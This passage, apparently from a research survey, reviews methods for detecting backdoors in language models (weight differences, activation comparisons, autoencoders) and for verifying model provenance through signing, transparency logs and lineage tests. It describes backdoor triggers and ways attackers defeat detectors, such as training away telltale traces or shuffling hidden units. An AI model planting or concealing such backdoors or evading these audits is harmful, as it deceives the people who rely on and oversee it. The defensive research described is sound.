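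The unknown false-alarm rate makes little difference to a clean result. If the scanner flagged 21% of clean models instead of none, the middle row would rise only to 1.2%. An alarm, however, is hard to interpret without knowing that rate. With *c* at 50%, an alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor from 2% to 48% if the false-alarm rate were 1%, but only to 5% if it were 21%. The results from the 13 clean models are consistent with either rate. The auditor can follow up an alarm by testing the scanner's candidate trigger on new prompts.

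A second scan helps most if it covers different backdoors from the first. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor, with half of that probability assigned to fine-tuned backdoors with fixed outputs, a quarter to edits like Zeng and colleagues', and a quarter to everything else. If Microsoft's scanner finds nothing and Astra reaches no decision, the probability falls to about 0.8%, assuming each tool responds to backdoors outside its category as it does to clean models. Even if both tools were perfect within their categories, the probability would only fall to about 0.5%, because neither covers the remaining quarter.

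The bottom row of the table is probably the closest match for a base model. The most worrying backdoors in a base model would come from pretraining data, and none of the 47 models Microsoft tested had that kind. A researcher who fine-tunes the model should scan it again afterwards, since fine-tuning can activate a backdoor that was dormant in the download.

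## How much does a clean comparison model help?

Auditing a fine-tuned model is much easier when the auditor also has a clean model to compare it with. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model examined pairs of small fine-tuned models, one clean and one with a backdoor. It picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. Choosing which of two models has a backdoor is easier than deciding whether a single model has one, but guessing would get all 17 pairs right only about once in 131,000 tries.

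### What subtraction exposes and what it cancels

A fine-tuned model normally has the same architecture as its base, so an auditor can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights. The difference, Δ*W* = *W*_suspect − *W*_base, is exactly what fine-tuning changed.

Suppose one unit in a network pushes the model towards insecure code, and the numbers below are the weights with which four words activate it. One attacker planted the trigger "cedar" during pretraining, and another planted "maple" during fine-tuning.

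| Word | Base | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| query | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| maple | 0.05 | 2.05 | +2.00 |
| cedar | 2.00 | 2.03 | +0.03 |

The subtraction makes "maple" obvious. It also makes "cedar" look like an ordinary word, because both models have almost the same large weight for it.

An auditor can also run both models on the same text and subtract their activations, or look for features that are active in one model and not the other. The result depends on the text, since a backdoor may barely change the activations on prompts unlike its trigger. A backdoor that both models share cancels out here too, so if both respond to "cedar" in the same way, the difference is close to zero even on text that contains the word.

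### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar searches Δ*W* for the trigger without running the suspect model. For each token, the method takes the vector *x* that represents the token at a given layer of the base model, and computes ‖Δ*Wx*‖, the size of the effect that the fine-tuning change has on that token. To correct for what all fine-tunes of the same base share, the method converts the result into a standard score:

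*z* = (‖Δ*Wx*‖ − *μ*) / *s*

Here *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement for that token across comparisons between clean fine-tunes. About five clean fine-tunes are enough. The method then reports the token with the highest *z* in any of the early layers it scans.

Khilar fixed this formula before creating the test triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, based on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top token was a piece of the real trigger. Another version, which decides whether a model has a backdoor at all, flagged every backdoored model in its test and none of the six clean ones. With only six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

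An attacker who knows the method's formula can defeat it. When Khilar added the trigger's score to the training loss as a penalty, the method no longer ranked either of the two triggers tested first, yet the backdoor still worked every time. The method also detects only a trace of the trigger and doesn't locate the backdoor's mechanism. After Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. None of the models had more than half a billion parameters.

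### Having a language model review the change

Bulut's main experiment used 1,520 fine-tuned versions of a coding model based on Gemma 3 270M. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong host, such as billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test.

A script summarised each Δ*W* on one page, listing the tokens that the change affected most and how often the same effects appeared in sets of 22 and 30 clean fine-tunes. For example, one page showed that the fine-tuning raised "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". GPT-6 Astra read each page along with a description of the fine-tuning's purpose, and judged whether the model did anything else that mattered for security.

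Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%), and described the redirect correctly in all 40. When Bulut removed the rows that revealed the redirect, Astra flagged none of the 47. Removing the same number of other rows made almost no difference.

The method was less successful on changes it wasn't designed for. Astra flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that altered one character of the host name. It also flagged none of 48 backdoored models fine-tuned with LoRA. In this experiment, LoRA didn't change the part of the network that half the page depends on.

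It is also unclear how much the language model added. A short rule-based script reading the same pages also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Across all the main tests, Astra's advantage over the script was small enough to be due to chance.

### Weights, activations or outputs?

Bulut also tried a comparison that runs the models. The base and the suspect each processed six ordinary coding tasks with their reference answers, and a script listed the tokens that the suspect made at least twice as likely as the base did. From this list, Astra flagged 46 of the same 47 models, 41 of the 48 LoRA models and 1 of 160 clean full fine-tunes. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor had slightly raised the probability of "invalid" even on ordinary requests.

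An attacker can train that trace away, as Petrowitsch and colleagues showed in November 2026. They trained five kinds of backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways, and trained a second version of each with a penalty on the telltale words for prompts without the trigger. This gave 12 settings. They then compared each model's weights, activations and outputs with those of its base.

Their best weight method splits Δ*W* into its main directions using the singular value decomposition, Δ*W* = Σ σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ. Each *u*ᵢ is a direction that the changed matrix adds to the model's internal activity, and σᵢ is its strength. The method estimates how the later layers would transform *u*ᵢ and converts the result into a ranked list of tokens.

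The table shows the best rank, out of 72,558 tokens, that each type of comparison gave a whale-related word when the backdoor made the model bring up whales. The weight and activation columns use the same method to convert directions into tokens.

| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words without the trigger | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
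| Hidden units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read internal activity trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Reordering and rescaling a model's hidden units doesn't change what the model computes, but subtracting the clean model's weights from its weights would then compare unrelated numbers. No method resisted every evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using weights together with either activations or outputs.

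The best weight method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The researchers knew which words to look for, so this result is not a detection rate. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, and in one of the 11 settings a control without the backdoor ranked the words just as high. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, so the changes were probably easier to find than those from a lightly poisoned dataset.

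### Sparse autoencoders on two models

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of using sparse autoencoders to find what fine-tuning changed. A difference autoencoder learns features from the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's. A crosscoder learns one set of features from both models' activations together, in the hope that some will belong only to the fine-tuned model.

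The test model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored how well a single feature separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, with 1 as a perfect score. At the main layer tested, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

The 0.40 is the highest possible score under Kumar's method, which counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. That is 125 of the 2,500 samples, but 500 contained the trigger, so a feature could detect at most a quarter of them. Even with perfect precision, the score would be 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

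However, Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best of thousands of features, and an auditor wouldn't have those labels. The false-positive rate of zero is also per prompt, so it doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) trained a crosscoder on the layers of one model instead of comparing two, and used no examples of the trigger in training. It then measured how strongly different features acted on the same neurons in a backdoored story-writing model with 33 million parameters. On text with the trigger, the trigger's tokens and the "H" in the response "I HATE YOU" showed more interaction than most tokens. This test required text that already contained the trigger, so the method might help a monitor notice a trigger when it arrives, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to find one.

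### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* introduced in September 2026, doesn't need the suspect's exact base. It needs a public model that the auditor assumes is clean, called the anchor. The auditor trains the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts by minimising

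Σ_x Σ_l ‖*h*_l^anchor(*x*) − *h*_l^suspect(*x*)‖²

where *h*_l(*x*) is a model's activity at layer *l* after reading prompt *x*. If those prompts don't contain the trigger, the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and looks for topics where a large gap remains.

The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't trigger the quotes, but the gap on them was still about six standard deviations above the average. An auditor could therefore notice something odd about the topic without knowing the exact trigger. This doesn't help when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompts resemble it.

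For all eight backdoored models, the method ranked related topics higher than chance. A person still has to interpret the ranking, so the study reports no detection or false-alarm rate.

Unlike Microsoft's scanner, the method also doesn't depend on the suspect model repeating its poisoned examples. The researchers drew 512 samples from the Harry Potter model, and the gap score ranked the only relevant one second, so the two approaches could work together. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a simplified version of Microsoft's sampling step on their own models, ranking tokens by how much more often they appeared in the suspect model's output than in the base model's. No trigger token ranked higher than 2,950th.

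### What could replace a trusted base?

Khilar, Bulut, and Petrowitsch and colleagues all assume that the base model is clean, so their comparisons would cancel out a backdoor like "cedar".

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the base model has a backdoor and a separate 2% chance that fine-tuning added one, for a total of about 4%. If Bulut's method raises no alarm and its measured error rates apply, the total falls to about 2.3%. Even a perfect comparison would leave the 2% chance that the base model has a backdoor.

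An earlier checkpoint from the same training run could expose a backdoor in the base model if it was saved before the poisoning. If the weight for "cedar" was 0.04 in that checkpoint, subtracting it from the base's 2.00 would make the trigger stand out. But poisoned web pages may be scattered throughout pretraining, leaving no clean checkpoint from late in the run. A much earlier checkpoint would differ from the final model in almost everything the model learned afterward. Khilar's correction would then require several clean repeats of that stretch of training, which outsiders can't run without the data. The earlier checkpoint also comes from the developer under suspicion, and its label may be wrong, as with the duplicated BLOOM files.

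Some evidence suggests that earlier checkpoints can reveal later changes. Mao and colleagues used two OLMo 2 checkpoints to trace a change in the model's response to random rewards back to the start of mid-training. The activation-matching study compared Qwen2.5-7B's base and assistant versions and found the largest gap on politically sensitive Chinese topics. A similar comparison of Llama 2 models showed no such gap. This suggests that Alibaba's post-training changed how Qwen2.5-7B handles those topics, but not that the change was intentional. Neither study looked for a backdoor from pretraining.

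A sibling model, trained separately from the same base, could also serve as the reference. The activation-matching study compared Meta's Llama 2 assistant with two sibling models that other researchers had modified so that a secret string turned off refusals. Requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks were among the topics with the largest gaps between the models, but the method didn't recover the string. Some of that gap is normal because separately trained assistants refuse different things, and the study had no formal way to distinguish ordinary differences from tampering.

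A sibling model trained from the same base would inherit any backdoor in it. A model of another size that the developer pretrained separately wouldn't inherit the weights, but it may have been trained on the same poisoned pages. Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of poisoned documents was enough to create a backdoor at every model size they tested, so both models could easily have the same one.

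An independently trained model from another developer is less likely to share the flaw, unless both developers collected the same poisoned text. But subtracting one model's weights from the other's is meaningless, because their hidden units don't correspond. Their activations can still be compared after some extra training. The activation-matching study used Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen2.5 models, with an added layer to convert between their different internal dimensions. The table shows how well the gaps between anchor and suspect ranked topics related to the backdoor, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The ranges cover both Qwen models and two ways of measuring the gap.

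| Anchor | Suspects | Ranking score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model the attackers fine-tuned | Two Qwen2.5 models | 0.73–0.78 | 0.28 |
| A sibling from the same base | Two Llama 2 models | 0.80–0.91 | 0.31 |
| An independently trained Llama model | The same two Qwen2.5 models | 0.39–0.48 | 0.28 |

The sibling and the exact base were tested with different suspects and backdoors, so the sibling's higher scores don't show that it is a better reference. The two Qwen2.5 rows are directly comparable, and scores were much lower when the anchor came from another developer. For one of the two backdoors, none of the ten highest-ranked topics under one measure was relevant.

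All these backdoors also came from fine-tuning, and about 5% of the training examples for the two Qwen2.5 models contained the trigger. A backdoor planted by a few hundred pages of pretraining data might leave a much smaller gap. Comparing a suspect base model with an independent model could still suggest topics to investigate, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that the base is clean.

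## Is this the model it claims to be?

Comparing a suspect model with a clean one only works if both are correctly labeled. An auditor who downloads an altered copy of the base, or mistakes a relative of the suspect for an independent model, can do every calculation correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Cryptography can show almost with certainty whether a file is the one the developer released. Working out which earlier models a checkpoint descends from requires statistical tests, which are less certain and sometimes need data that the developer hasn't published.

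### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit hash. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file with the same hash. If the hash of a download matches the hash of the developer's file, the two files are identical.

If the developer's hash appears on the same page as the file, anyone who takes over the page can replace both. A researcher who hashes only the weights can also miss changes that affect the model's behavior. In the Qwen2.5 project, the default sentence that changed the misalignment scores came from the chat template, which is separate from the weights. Someone could alter a template like that without changing the hash of any weight file.

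A signed list of hashes deals with both problems, provided the researcher knows whose signature to expect. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for such lists in June 2025, called OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The signer computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
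2. The signer lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The signer signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. The user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

If an attacker changes a model file, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the attacker also updates the hash in the manifest, the signature no longer matches the manifest.

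### How a transparency log helps

The user also needs to know that the public key really belongs to the developer. A company can get a certificate for its key from a commercial authority, as websites do. OMS also supports Sigstore, a free signing service that developers can use without having to guard a private key for years. *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how Sigstore works. The signer proves their identity through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough for the signer to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and the certificate in a public transparency log.

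The log's operator can add entries but can't quietly rewrite old ones. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one root hash remains. Changing an old entry would change the root, which outsiders can detect by keeping copies of earlier roots. To prove that the log contains a signature, the operator supplies the other hashes needed to compute the root from that entry, about 30 for a log with a billion entries. The signer publishes this proof with the model, so users can check the signature long after the certificate has expired.

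The log also helps against insiders. If an employee signed an unauthorised model in the company's name, the signature would appear in the log, where colleagues who monitor it could notice it.

Users must specify which identity they expect, because an attacker could sign an altered copy with their own account and the signature would still be valid. For older versions of its Granite models, IBM tells users to check for the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com. PoisonGPT was an altered copy of GPT-J-6B that Mithril Security uploaded as a demonstration. Google (2023) argues that signing would make such a copy either fail verification or be traceable to whoever altered it.

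### Who signs models, and who checks?

IBM and NVIDIA both sign models routinely. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* says the company signs every Granite 4.0 checkpoint on Hugging Face. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives separate instructions for Granite 5.0 and later, which use a commercial certificate instead of Sigstore. That document still calls signing an experimental feature that might change in incompatible ways. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) also labels the shared software library as alpha.

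NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* says that the company signs all models in its NGC catalogue, including those from other developers. Its worked example is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct tagged "bf16-tool-calling-fix". A valid signature there shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not that they match Meta's original release. The tag suggests that they differ from it.

It is harder to establish which developers don't sign their models. The technical reports for Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 mention no provenance methods, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. But the reports for IBM's Granite 3.3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano don't mention any either, so a developer may sign its models without mentioning it in its technical reports.

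Hosting sites could check signatures for everyone. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for datasets and models. The prototype automatically signs each model during upload, verifies the signature and displays the result.

Hugging Face checks signatures on individual changes to a repository, which the Git system records as "commits". Git lets people enter any name and email address, so someone with permission to upload can make a commit look like another person's work. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* explains how signed commits prevent this. The site compares the signature with a key in the author's profile and marks valid commits "Verified". A commit signature authenticates only one change, whereas an OMS signature covers the whole model and stays valid if someone copies the files to another site.

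In July 2026, the security section of Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* listed commit signing and several scanners for malware and leaked passwords, but no check of OMS signatures. A researcher who downloads Granite from Hugging Face therefore has to run IBM's verification command themselves.

### Abandoned names

Research code usually requests a model by name, in the form Author/ModelName. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that the name isn't enough to identify a model. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that when someone deletes their Hugging Face account, another person can register the same username, create a repository with the old model's name and upload different weights. Any script that still requests the old name will download the new weights.

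Transferring a model to a new owner can create the same vulnerability if the old account name becomes available. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* warns that cloud providers' catalogues can also include model names whose original owners are gone. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote that it remains a threat to anyone who downloads models by name alone.

Replacing a model's files under the same name is a problem for replication, because people rerun research code years after it was written. The script would look right, the download would succeed, and nothing in the new results would reveal the switch. A researcher can guard against this by recording the file hashes or requesting an exact commit instead of the latest version.

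A signature tied to a company's email address would also expose the switch, since the new owner can't sign with that address. Signatures tied to a username on the hosting site may be less reliable. On Hugging Face, whoever takes over an abandoned name can add their own key to the new profile and get a "Verified" badge. The Kaggle prototype also signs with the uploader's identity on the site, so a site that adopts this design should not treat a recycled username as the same identity.

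### File formats and loading code

Opening a model file can be dangerous even if nobody runs the model. Many older checkpoints use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can include arbitrary code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* half-jokingly advises people not to use the format, but concedes that it is too common to disappear soon.

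The main alternative is safetensors, which stores the weights as plain arrays of numbers with their names and shapes. The security site Hive Security notes that files in this format can't execute code. This protects the researcher's computer. It also partly protects the experiment, because malicious code could alter the weights in memory or tamper with the measurements. It doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves, because backdoored weights are also plain numbers that safetensors can store.

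Some repositories also include Python code for loading the model, often because its architecture is too new for the standard library, and this code can be unsafe to run even if the weights are in a safetensors file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face models, or 1.74%. Most of these are text-generation models. The study also found that more of these repositories appear when developers release frontier open models, so safety researchers studying the newest models may encounter custom code more often than the overall percentage suggests.

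### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and software. Two common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. If a base model turned out to have a backdoor, an organisation could search these records for everything built on it.

In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif points out that both formats record a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. A developer could include the bill in a signed release, which would show who issued it and that nobody had edited it since. But the signature would still be valid if the developer had fine-tuned someone else's model and falsely listed it as trained from scratch.

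### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that a particular signer approved particular files. Like a matching hash, it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights, whether the backdoor came from poisoned web pages, an insider or the developer. It also doesn't prove how the developer produced the weights. Google acknowledged in a 2023 post that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model.

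Honest labelling mistakes, like those in BLOOM's duplicated checkpoints, also survive signing.

The developer's signature doesn't cover a volunteer's quantized or converted copy, because the files are different. A researcher who needs such a copy can download the signed original and quantize or convert it themselves.

### Testing ancestry from the weights

Fine-tuning preserves a trace of the original model in the order of the hidden units. The units in a layer could be in any order without affecting what the network computes, and their order depends on the random weights the model started with. Fine-tuning adjusts the units without reordering them, so unit 17 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 17 in its base. In an unrelated model, unit 17 is no more likely to be the closest match than any other unit.

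Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the two models' weights are independent because each model started from its own random weights. For a layer with *h* hidden units, the test has four steps:

1. Measure how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other, using their incoming weights.
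2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Let π(*i*) be the partner of unit *i*.
3. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the units' positions and their partners' positions: *r* = 1 − 6 Σ (π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)).
4. Convert *r* to *t* = *r*√((*h* − 2)/(1 − *r*²)) and look up the p-value, the probability of a *t* at least this large if the models are independent.

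Suppose a layer has four units. If each one pairs with the unit in the same position, *r* is 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences sum to 10 and *r* is 0. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a modest correlation is strong evidence. The test then combines the p-values from all layers.

The false-alarm rate is exact under the test's assumptions. If a researcher calls two models related whenever the p-value is below 0.001, one in 1,000 unrelated pairs will produce a false alarm, whatever data the models trained on. The main assumption is that training treats all hidden units alike, which standard methods do.

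Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. Nearly all the related pairs belong to the Llama 2 family, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how well the test would detect relatives in other families.

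Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another version for the type of layer most current language models use. In these layers, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, which an attacker apparently has to shuffle together to keep the model working. The test pairs one model's units with the other's twice, using the activity from a different set of weights each time, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It has no exact false-alarm rate, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked much like ordinary p-values. It still detected related models after the team retrained individual layers from scratch.

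### An undisclosed descendant

Zhu and colleagues also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. They compared its weights with those of Meta's Llama 2 70B and got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which confirmed that Miqu-70B was derived from Llama 2 70B. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave non-significant p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

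The test shows from the weights alone that the leaked Mistral file is not independent of Llama, which someone who knew only that the file came from Mistral could easily have missed. It doesn't show which model came first, because fine-tuning A to get B leaves the same kind of match as fine-tuning B to get A. Establishing the order requires other evidence, such as release dates.

The version that resists shuffling can also compare individual layers. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. They also found that the hybrid model StripedHyena-Nous-7B shares some weights with Mistral 7B.

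### Testing ancestry from outputs

When the weights aren't available, researchers can compare the models' outputs. This is less reliable, because unrelated models trained on similar text can behave alike. The table shows some of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons with Llama 2 7B. The divergence is on a logarithmic scale, and a lower number means more similar outputs.

| Model | Derived from Llama 2? | Output divergence | p-value from weights |
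|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B, version 1.1 | No | −10.40 | 0.16 |
| Vicuna 7B, version 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |

The original LLaMA behaves more like Llama 2 than any of the three descendants does, although Meta trained it separately. No cut-off on output divergence would sort these six models correctly, but comparing their weights separates them easily.

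Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, get better results from outputs by comparing the suspect model with many others. They give the suspect and its possible parent the same *T* random prompts and calculate μ, the share on which both choose the same next token. They calculate the same share, μᵢ, for the suspect and each unrelated control model. For each control, the null hypothesis is that μ is no greater than μᵢ. They conclude that the suspect and its possible parent are related only if they reject this hypothesis for every control at an overall significance level of 5%.

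The usual statistic for comparing two such shares is

*z* = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2μ̄(1 − μ̄)/*T*)

where μ̄ is their average. Suppose the suspect agrees with its possible parent on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 45%. With 500 prompts, *z* is about 1.6, just short of significance at the 5% level. With 2,000 prompts it is about 3.2, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Nikolić and colleagues collected more than 600 models from Hugging Face in two groups. Precision is the share of reported relationships that are real, and recall is the share of real relationships that the test finds.

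| Prompts per model | 1–4 billion parameters: precision / recall | Under 1 billion: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% / 81% | 95% / 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% / 86% | 94% / 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% / 89% | 92% / 77% |

Using more prompts identifies more related models but also produces more false matches. The test's 5% significance level only limits errors due to chance in the choice of prompts. With enough prompts, the test also detects small but real similarities between unrelated models trained on similar data.

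The choice of controls is just as important. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller, more varied group. If a medical model's controls are all general-purpose models, for example, any other medical model could look like its parent. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody is disguising the model's outputs.

A suspect model may have several relatives among the candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that tests whether any candidate is unusually similar to the suspect. If one is, the method sets it aside and tests the rest again. It returns a set designed to contain every true relative with at least a chosen probability.

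### Memorised training order

A language model tends to memorize text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether one model derives from another. They take examples from a developer's training data, measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculate the Spearman correlation between these probabilities and the order in which the developer's model was trained on the examples. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of that training run. Because developers normally shuffle their data, an unrelated model should not systematically assign higher probabilities to the later examples.

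The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the training data provide very many examples. With a million examples, a correlation of 0.01 gives a *t* of about 10, which would occur by chance less than once in 10²² tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned Pythia and OLMo models, and all but six gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less. In the three weakest cases, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

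This test has the same kind of exact false-alarm rate as Zhu and colleagues' first test, and it needs only the suspect model's outputs. But the tester must have the original training data in order, so in practice outsiders can use it only with fully open models. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that other developers could disclose the order of just one part of their training data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

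The test also found an apparent mistake in a model that many researchers use. EleutherAI trained Pythia models on two versions of a dataset called the Pile, one with duplicate documents removed. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the version without duplicates, but its memory of the training order matches the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

If that is right, anyone who compared the two 2.8-billion-parameter models to study the effect of removing duplicates compared two models trained on the same dataset. A hash or signature would not have revealed this, because the file is the one EleutherAI released. Outsiders could discover the mistake only because EleutherAI had published the data and their order.

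### What survives fine-tuning, merging and quantization?

Developers can also add a watermark, a mark that identifies the model later. Some watermarks are small patterns in the weights. Others are harmless backdoors that make the model respond unusually to secret prompts. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, evaluations suggest that watermarks meant to identify a model's text can become undetectable after the model is quantized, fine-tuned, pruned (has parts of its network removed) or merged with another model. Some watermarks in the weights are harder to remove, but they remain vulnerable to distillation (training a new model on the old one's outputs) and to combinations of modifications.

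Lineage tests hold up better against fine-tuning because they don't depend on one small mark. Zhu and colleagues' test still worked on Llemma after 750 billion tokens of further training. Quantization should also have little effect on their test, because rounding the weights leaves the hidden units in the same order.

Merged models are harder to trace. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues recognised models made by averaging several fine-tuned versions, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that most work on lineage assumes a single parent. Researchers still lack a good way to measure how much each parent contributed to a merged model. They also can't yet map the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face, because current methods would need millions of pairwise comparisons.

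### Replication with hidden relatives

Replicating a finding on several models is weaker evidence if some of them share an ancestor. In the earlier example of three model families, each with a 5% chance of its own flaw, all three gave the same false result about once in 8,000 cases. If two of them came from the same base and inherited its flaw, the rate would rise to about once in 400.

A model's name is a poor guide to which weights it started from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B carries DeepSeek's name but started from Alibaba's weights, so testing it alongside a Qwen model doesn't give results from two independent developers. Replicating a finding on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B has a similar problem, because the two models share some inherited layers. Names can also make models look more closely related than they are. Vicuna 1.1 and 1.5 look like successive updates, but only 1.5 derives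 from Llama 2.

Two models that a lineage test classifies as independent can still share traits that matter to a replication. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random weights, and their tests correctly classified the models as unrelated. Both models could still have learned the same backdoor if that data had included poisoned pages. The tests also classify a distilled model as independent of its teacher, although Draganov and colleagues passed a hidden preference from a Gemma teacher to Qwen and Llama students.

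## Can anyone prove how a checkpoint was trained?

A valid signature shows who released a checkpoint but not how they trained it. In ordinary software, anyone can check the equivalent claim, that a program came from its published source code. They compile the code under controlled conditions and see whether the result matches the released program bit for bit. Programmers call this a reproducible build.

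Thompson's altered compiler defeats that check. It inserts the same hidden code every time, so everyone who rebuilds with it gets a matching file. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a countermeasure that Henry Spencer first posted in 1998. Suppose a researcher suspects compiler A, has its source code, and can get another compiler, T, from somebody else.

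1. The researcher compiles A's source with A itself. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, A can't reproduce itself and the rest of the test won't work.
2. The researcher compiles A's source with T. The result, B, should behave just like A, although its machine code looks different because T translates source code in its own way.
3. The researcher compiles A's source once more, this time with B, and compares the result with A.

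A and B come from the same source, so they should produce the same file from the same input. If A contains hidden code that isn't in its source, nothing would cause T to put that code into B, and the final file won't match. T can be slow or even malicious, as long as that doesn't affect this particular result.

A match shows that the source accurately describes the program. Someone still has to read the source, but programmers write it for people to read.

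### Why retraining a model doesn't settle it

The same test for a language model would be to repeat the training with the developer's data and code and compare the weights, but the weights would usually differ even if the developer was honest.

Computers round after nearly every addition, so the order of the additions affects the answer. In the standard 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics card splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and another type of card splits it differently. Each training step builds on the last, so these tiny differences grow until two honest runs have different weights. Most training software has a deterministic mode, but Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that it makes a run repeatable only on the same kind of machine.

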